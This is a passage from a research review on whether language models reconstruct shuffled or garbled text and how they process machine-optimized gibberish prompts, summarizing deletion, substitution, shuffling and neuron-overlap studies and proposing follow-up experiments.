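In the first layer, agreement was nearly as high for shuffled sentences as for intact ones. The gap widened through the middle of the network, while agreement for paraphrases moved closer to the intact level.

This is better evidence about whether models rebuild sentences than Duan and colleagues' similarity curves, because the sentences didn't all end in the same question. But Wu and Khosla averaged the states over all tokens, so if a decoder rebuilt a sentence only at the last word, the result would hardly change. Half of their models were BERT-type, and none had more than about 7 billion parameters. Their sentences were also 18 to 35 words long, and a person would struggle to unscramble 30 words too.

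Models often fail to restore the order of even four characters. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, used 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order. They gave 12 models all 23 wrong orders of each expression and asked for the right order and the meaning. Without step-by-step reasoning, the best model restored the right order 31% of the time and GPT-4o 23%. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20% to 62%, but it helped most other models much less.

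Kang and colleagues report that models often explained an expression correctly but failed to restore its order. This is good evidence that understanding doesn't always require restoring the order. However, the four characters of a fixed expression are usually enough to identify it, much as "bush", "beat", "the" and "around" identify an English one, so a model can understand it without knowing their order. In a sentence such as "The lawyer saved the author", by contrast, the order determines who saved whom.

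Computer programs are a stricter test. Chen and colleagues also ran their shuffled-reasoning experiment on programming problems, shuffling the words only within each line. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 65.7% of the problems, about as many as with the original reasoning (63.5%). It solved 27.2% when the shuffling covered the whole text, 20.6% when random words replaced the real ones, and none without the reasoning.

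So at least one recent model can make good use of text whose order is damaged only locally. It may have restored the order while writing the program, or picked up the idea of the solution from the shuffled lines and written its own code. This ability can vary a lot even between versions of the same model. When the lines were shuffled, the score of the chat version of OLMo-3.1-32B fell from 55.9% to 3.9%, while that of the plain pretrained version fell only from 53.2% to 35.0%.

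### An experiment that could decide

The clearest test would use pairs of sentences with the same words but opposite answers. Denning and colleagues' sentences would suit it because a lawyer is about as likely to save an author as an author is to save a lawyer. The two versions of the gecko problem would also work.

The garbled text has to preserve some information about word order, as strings found by search apparently do. Shuffling the words would turn both sentences of a pair into the same jumble, and no reader could tell which sentence it came from. Researchers could instead use Duan and colleagues' search to find a string for each sentence, then ask the same question about both, such as "Who was saved?"

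A model that works only from loose keywords would tend to give the same answer to both strings in a pair, so it would rarely get both right. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. If models did much better than that, they would have to be using more than the set of keywords.

A model could tell two garbled strings apart just by the order in which the keywords appear. If "lawyer" comes before "author" in one string and after it in the other, the model could treat the first person as the rescuer without reconstructing the original sentence. Researchers should therefore include pairs of strings in which the keywords appear in the same order. If the model still answered both correctly, the difference between its answers would have to come from the other tokens or from the exact positions of the keywords.

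Pairs in which one sentence is more plausible would instead test whether a model relies on the string or on what usually happens. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) lists such pairs, including "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". If a model answered that the cat did the chasing in both cases, it would be relying on what usually happens.

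Correct answers still wouldn't show when the model combined the words. To test this, researchers could add a full stop after each string and mask attention so that the question's tokens, and all later tokens, can attend to the full stop but not to the string. If the model still answered correctly, it must have computed who saved whom before processing the question. If it failed, it might have been combining the words only when the question required it. Researchers would also need to apply the same masking to clean sentences as a control, because models may normally attend to individual earlier words even when nothing is garbled.

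## Whether machine-made gibberish is read like ordinary text

Duan and colleagues started their search from the words of a real sentence, so it makes sense to treat their strings as badly damaged English. For other machine-made prompts, the algorithm starts from arbitrary tokens and keeps the changes that make a model more likely to produce a chosen text. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) reported that many ordinary prompts have an unintelligible counterpart that makes a model respond in a similar way. These "evil twins" also work on models other than the one used to find them.

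Researchers disagree about why such prompts work. The prompts may contain damaged natural language, which models read much as they read typos. Or the search may have found responses that have nothing to do with how people use words, in which case the prompts reveal little about how models handle garbled text.

### Evidence that models process gibberish differently

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared human-written and machine-made prompts in OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, two small models without chat training. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. People wrote prompts like "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", while an automatic search produced five-token prompts like "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]". In the larger model, the machine-made prompts gave the right answer 46.1% of the time and the human ones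 28.8%, although the model was far worse at predicting the text of the machine-made prompts.

The researchers then recorded which MLP neurons each prompt activated. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of neurons that two prompts activate, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The average overlap was 33–66% between prompts of the same kind and 13–26% between prompts of different kinds. These ranges include a third kind of prompt, made of vectors that don't correspond to any tokens. Linear classifiers could also distinguish human-written prompts from machine-made ones in every layer, even on types of fact they hadn't been trained on. Kervadec and colleagues concluded that the models have a separate pathway for unnatural language.

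The difference in overlap between prompts of the same kind and prompts of different kinds may be smaller than reported. The published pseudocode also compares each prompt with itself, which adds overlaps of 100% to the average. With eight prompts per type of fact, a true average of 24% between different prompts would come out at about 33%. Without these self-comparisons, the lowest figure for prompts of the same kind might be no higher than some of the figures for different kinds, though the highest would still be well above them.

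Many neurons typical of the machine-made prompts respond to computer code and odd symbols, but the prompts contain such symbols. The main analysis also found only four such neurons in each model, although looser criteria gave similar results. A useful control would add the same junk to human-written prompts. If the same neurons became active, they would be responding to the junk, whether or not it helped produce the answer.

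In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token prompts that would make a chat model write a particular Wikipedia sentence, news headline or line from a business email. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2-Chat and Vicuna. For the Wikipedia sentences, the search succeeded 66% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 40% with LLaMA2-7B.

They then took LLaMA2-7B's final-layer state at the last token of each prompt and plotted these states in two dimensions. Successful gibberish, random tokens and natural prompts formed separate clusters. But every natural prompt had the form "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target, so they would probably have clustered together anyway.

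The gap between gibberish and random tokens needs another explanation. The final state mainly determines the next token, and the model was about to write a target sentence after gibberish but usually to reply that the input made no sense after random tokens. The clusters may reflect what the model was about to write rather than how it had read the prompt. Comparing earlier layers, with natural prompts in many forms, would be more informative.

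Other results in the same paper suggest that the gibberish is partly linguistic. The prompt found for a sentence about Hennepin Avenue, a street in Minneapolis, included "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota". Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", though neither word ever appeared in the target sentences. The search also succeeded less than 3% of the time when the target was a random string, so it couldn't make a model write just any text.

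### Three kinds of token

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) argues that models read machine-made gibberish similarly to ordinary text. All three researchers behind the 2023 study took part, so the paper is more a second look with different methods than a dispute between rival groups. It covers six Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reports results for Pythia-6.9B in the most detail.

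They gave that model passages from Wikipedia and recorded its continuations. Then they searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations, which gave them 208 pairs of natural and machine-made prompts. One natural prompt ended with a critic's name, the words "of Slant Magazine wrote" and an opening quotation mark. The model continued, "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The matching machine-made prompt included "Ryan", "184" and "critics", and also ended with an opening quotation mark.

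The researchers first deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the model's continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the machine-made prompts, and about 20% of all tokens were *removable*. Because each deletion started from the already shortened prompt, these tokens were unnecessary together, not just individually. Nearly half of them (46.6%) were digits, punctuation, code or other non-linguistic material, compared with 24.1% of the tokens that remained. The search had to fill exactly ten token positions, so some tokens were probably just padding.

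Next, they tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were *keyword-like*, with only a few substitutes, which tended to have related meanings. For example, "Ireland" could become "Irish", and "Tehran" could become "Iran". Others were *replaceable*, with many unrelated substitutes, even though deleting them changed the continuation.

The word "replaceable" overstates how freely these tokens can be swapped. In their examples, the researchers separate tokens with more than 50 substitutes from those with fewer, but 50 is only 0.5% of the candidates they tried. The average token had about 303 substitutes, or 3%, and half of all tokens had 15 or fewer. The test was strict, since it required exactly the same continuation, but the identity of most of these tokens still mattered to some extent.

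These figures help explain why Cherepanova and Zou broke more than 70% of their prompts by deleting or replacing one token at random. If about a fifth of a prompt's tokens are removable, deleting one at random should break it about 80% of the time, so the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Removing all the punctuation broke 97% of the prompts, but that often meant removing several tokens at once.

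#### The last token

The last token of a machine-made prompt could almost never be removed without changing the continuation, and nearly every replacement changed the continuation drastically. The last token also usually led naturally into the continuation. Neighbouring tokens within the prompt mostly formed pairs that never occur in Pythia's training data, but the last token and the first token of the continuation formed pairs about as common as those in ordinary text.

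We would expect this of a decoder, which predicts the next token from the last position. An opening quotation mark makes a quotation likely, and a word such as "critics" can then influence what the quotation is about.

The order of the earlier tokens matters too. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens and measured how closely the new continuation matched the original, with 1 meaning an exact match. The score was 0.03 when they shuffled everything and only 0.06 when they left the last token in place. Some neighbouring tokens may be fragments of one word, which shuffling would separate.

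#### The same tests on natural prompts

| Test on Pythia-6.9B | Machine-made prompts | Natural prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one removable token | 73.2% | Over 99.5% |
| Share of tokens removed | About 20% | 61% |
| Match after shuffling all tokens | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Match after shuffling all but the last | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Natural prompts also contained replaceable and keyword-like tokens, and their last token mattered even more than in machine-made prompts. After some tokens were deleted, many natural prompts read like telegrams or lists of words. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that machine-made prompts work because of how models process language in general.

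The comparison supports this, but the natural prompts were about four times as long, so they had more room for redundancy. One result is also evidence against it. In OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only chat model tested, the researchers could shorten just 27% of the machine-made prompts but 92% of the natural ones.

Finding the same kinds of token in machine-made gibberish and ordinary text doesn't show that the model processes them in the same way. A classifier that can tell them apart doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms for them either, since a classifier could probably separate English from French too. The two positions are compatible if the model uses the same general methods on both kinds of text, even though they activate different neurons.

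### Do the findings hold in newer models?

The closest thing to a replication is Melamed, McCabe and Huang's *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025). They studied 17 open models, mostly from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families, along with a small model they trained on children's stories. None had more than 3 billion parameters.

The deletion test measured how much the model's distribution of continuations changed when a token was removed. In both natural and machine-made prompts, one token usually mattered far more than the rest, and it was often the final punctuation mark. For example, in "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the full stop scored 14.8 and "Tom" scored 7.7. In the machine-made counterpart, the full stop scored 16.2 and the next most important token, "Bee", scored 2.8. So the last token does still seem to have special weight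 in newer models.

The finding that the two kinds of prompt differ internally also holds. Linear probes separated them with high accuracy, even using only a few dimensions of the internal state. Oddly, similar probes did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from random ones, so it is unclear what the successful probes detected.

Melamed and colleagues then set to zero the dimensions that differed most between machine-made and ordinary prompts. If machine-made prompts relied on a special pathway, this should have disrupted the predictions for them more. In most layers, it changed the predictions for both kinds about equally, and more than zeroing random dimensions did. This is evidence against a separate pathway, but not strong evidence, because those dimensions may simply have large values that matter for any text.

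The researchers also used the logit lens to compare each pair of prompts layer by layer. In the chat models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and became similar again at the end. The similarity at the end was inevitable, because the researchers had kept only pairs that led to similar outputs. The early similarity could come partly from shared last tokens, such as a full stop. The divergence in the middle is more interesting, because it suggests that the model reaches similar predictions in somewhat different ways.

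Nobody seems to have repeated the neuron-overlap test on these newer models. In the 2023 study, human and machine-made prompts tended to overlap more in the larger OPT model than in the smaller one, but two models are too few to show a trend.

#### Why the prompts are unreadable

The strange appearance of these prompts may be due more to the search than to the model. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, point out that an ordinary search looks for the question $q$ that makes an answer $a$ as likely as possible, with no reward for readability. They add a second term:

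$$\text{minimize}\quad -\log P(a\mid q)-\log P(q).$$

$P(q)$ is the probability that a language model gives to the question itself, which is tiny for gibberish. Researchers tested this on 371 trivia questions with a version of Llama-3.2-1B. When the answer was the racing driver Sebastian Vettel, an ordinary search found a string of junk that ended in "driver", while the researchers' method found "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". An AI judge rated their method's question the most plausible of four candidates in 329 of the 371 cases.

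Readable prompts exist alongside the gibberish, and a search designed to find them can do so. But a standard search with the second term still produced mostly gibberish when it started from random tokens. It did much better when it started from a readable question. The prompts found by the ordinary search also made the answers more likely than the original questions did, so gibberish can have a stronger effect than normal language.

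Deleting tokens from ordinary text can also produce gibberish. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, searched for tokens to delete from prompts that contained solved examples. Deleting about half the tokens raised the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on six classification tasks from 69.6% to 77.5%. The remaining tokens kept their original order and often included the names of the categories, so the prompts look like nonsense but are clearly damaged natural language. The gain also means that some readable words had been lowering accuracy.

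#### Effects that don't depend on meaning

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the other view. The researchers searched for instructions that were unrelated to the task but would still change a model's answers to difficult science questions. Some were readable, and others were mostly meaningless characters. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model tested.

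| Aim of the search | Ordinary instructions | Readable but irrelevant | Mostly gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| Always choose option A | 92.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

Gibberish raised accuracy as much as readable text did, but was much worse at making the model choose a particular option. The other three models also chose option A less often with gibberish than with readable text, though the difference was small for one. Batorski and colleagues conclude that steering a model to a specific output requires coherent language.

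The gibberish still contained a few English words about the format of the answer, which may account for much of the improvement in accuracy. Testing those words alone would show how much the meaningless characters contributed.

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, found that the machine-made prompts that worked on the most models contained more English words and depended less on word order. These prompts probably rely on what the models share, including ordinary word meanings, while prompts that work on fewer models may exploit quirks of a single model.

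### What this means for filtering

If deleting a token doesn't change the text a model writes, the model may have filtered that token out. Or the token may have had a small effect that didn't change which token was most likely at any step. To tell these apart, researchers would have to look at the model's probabilities as well as its text.

A replaceable token needs a different explanation, because the model depends more on its presence than on its meaning. If the token receives a fifth of a head's attention, the head copies a fifth less from everything else and adds the token's own value vector. Any token with a similar weight and value vector would have the same effect, and deleting the token would undo it. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* describes this kind of change, a rescaling plus a shift, in cases where long runs of meaningless tokens improve a model's reasoning. A replaceable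 token may also just keep its neighbours apart. Deleting the semicolon from "foot ; ball" would let the model read "football".

Keyword-like tokens are the ones the model must read. Their substitutes tend to have related meanings, so the model has to work out what the tokens mean as well as select them. Judging by the shuffling results, it also has to work out how they fit with their neighbours.

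| Result of the test | Likely explanation | Has the model filtered the token out? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting it changes nothing | Low weight, a small contribution or padding | Possibly, if the probabilities also stay the same |
| Many unrelated tokens can replace it, but deleting it changes the output | It shifts attention, position or the boundaries between words | No, though its meaning matters little |
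| Only tokens with related meanings can replace it | The model uses its meaning | No |

Duan and colleagues ranked tokens only by deletion, so a high-ranking token could have acted like a keyword or just filled a position that another token could fill. Replacing the noise tokens with random ones would show whether their identity matters, but researchers would also need to delete the noise altogether to find out whether the model discards it. If deletion did harm but random replacement didn't, the model's output would depend on the noise tokens being present but not on what they mean.
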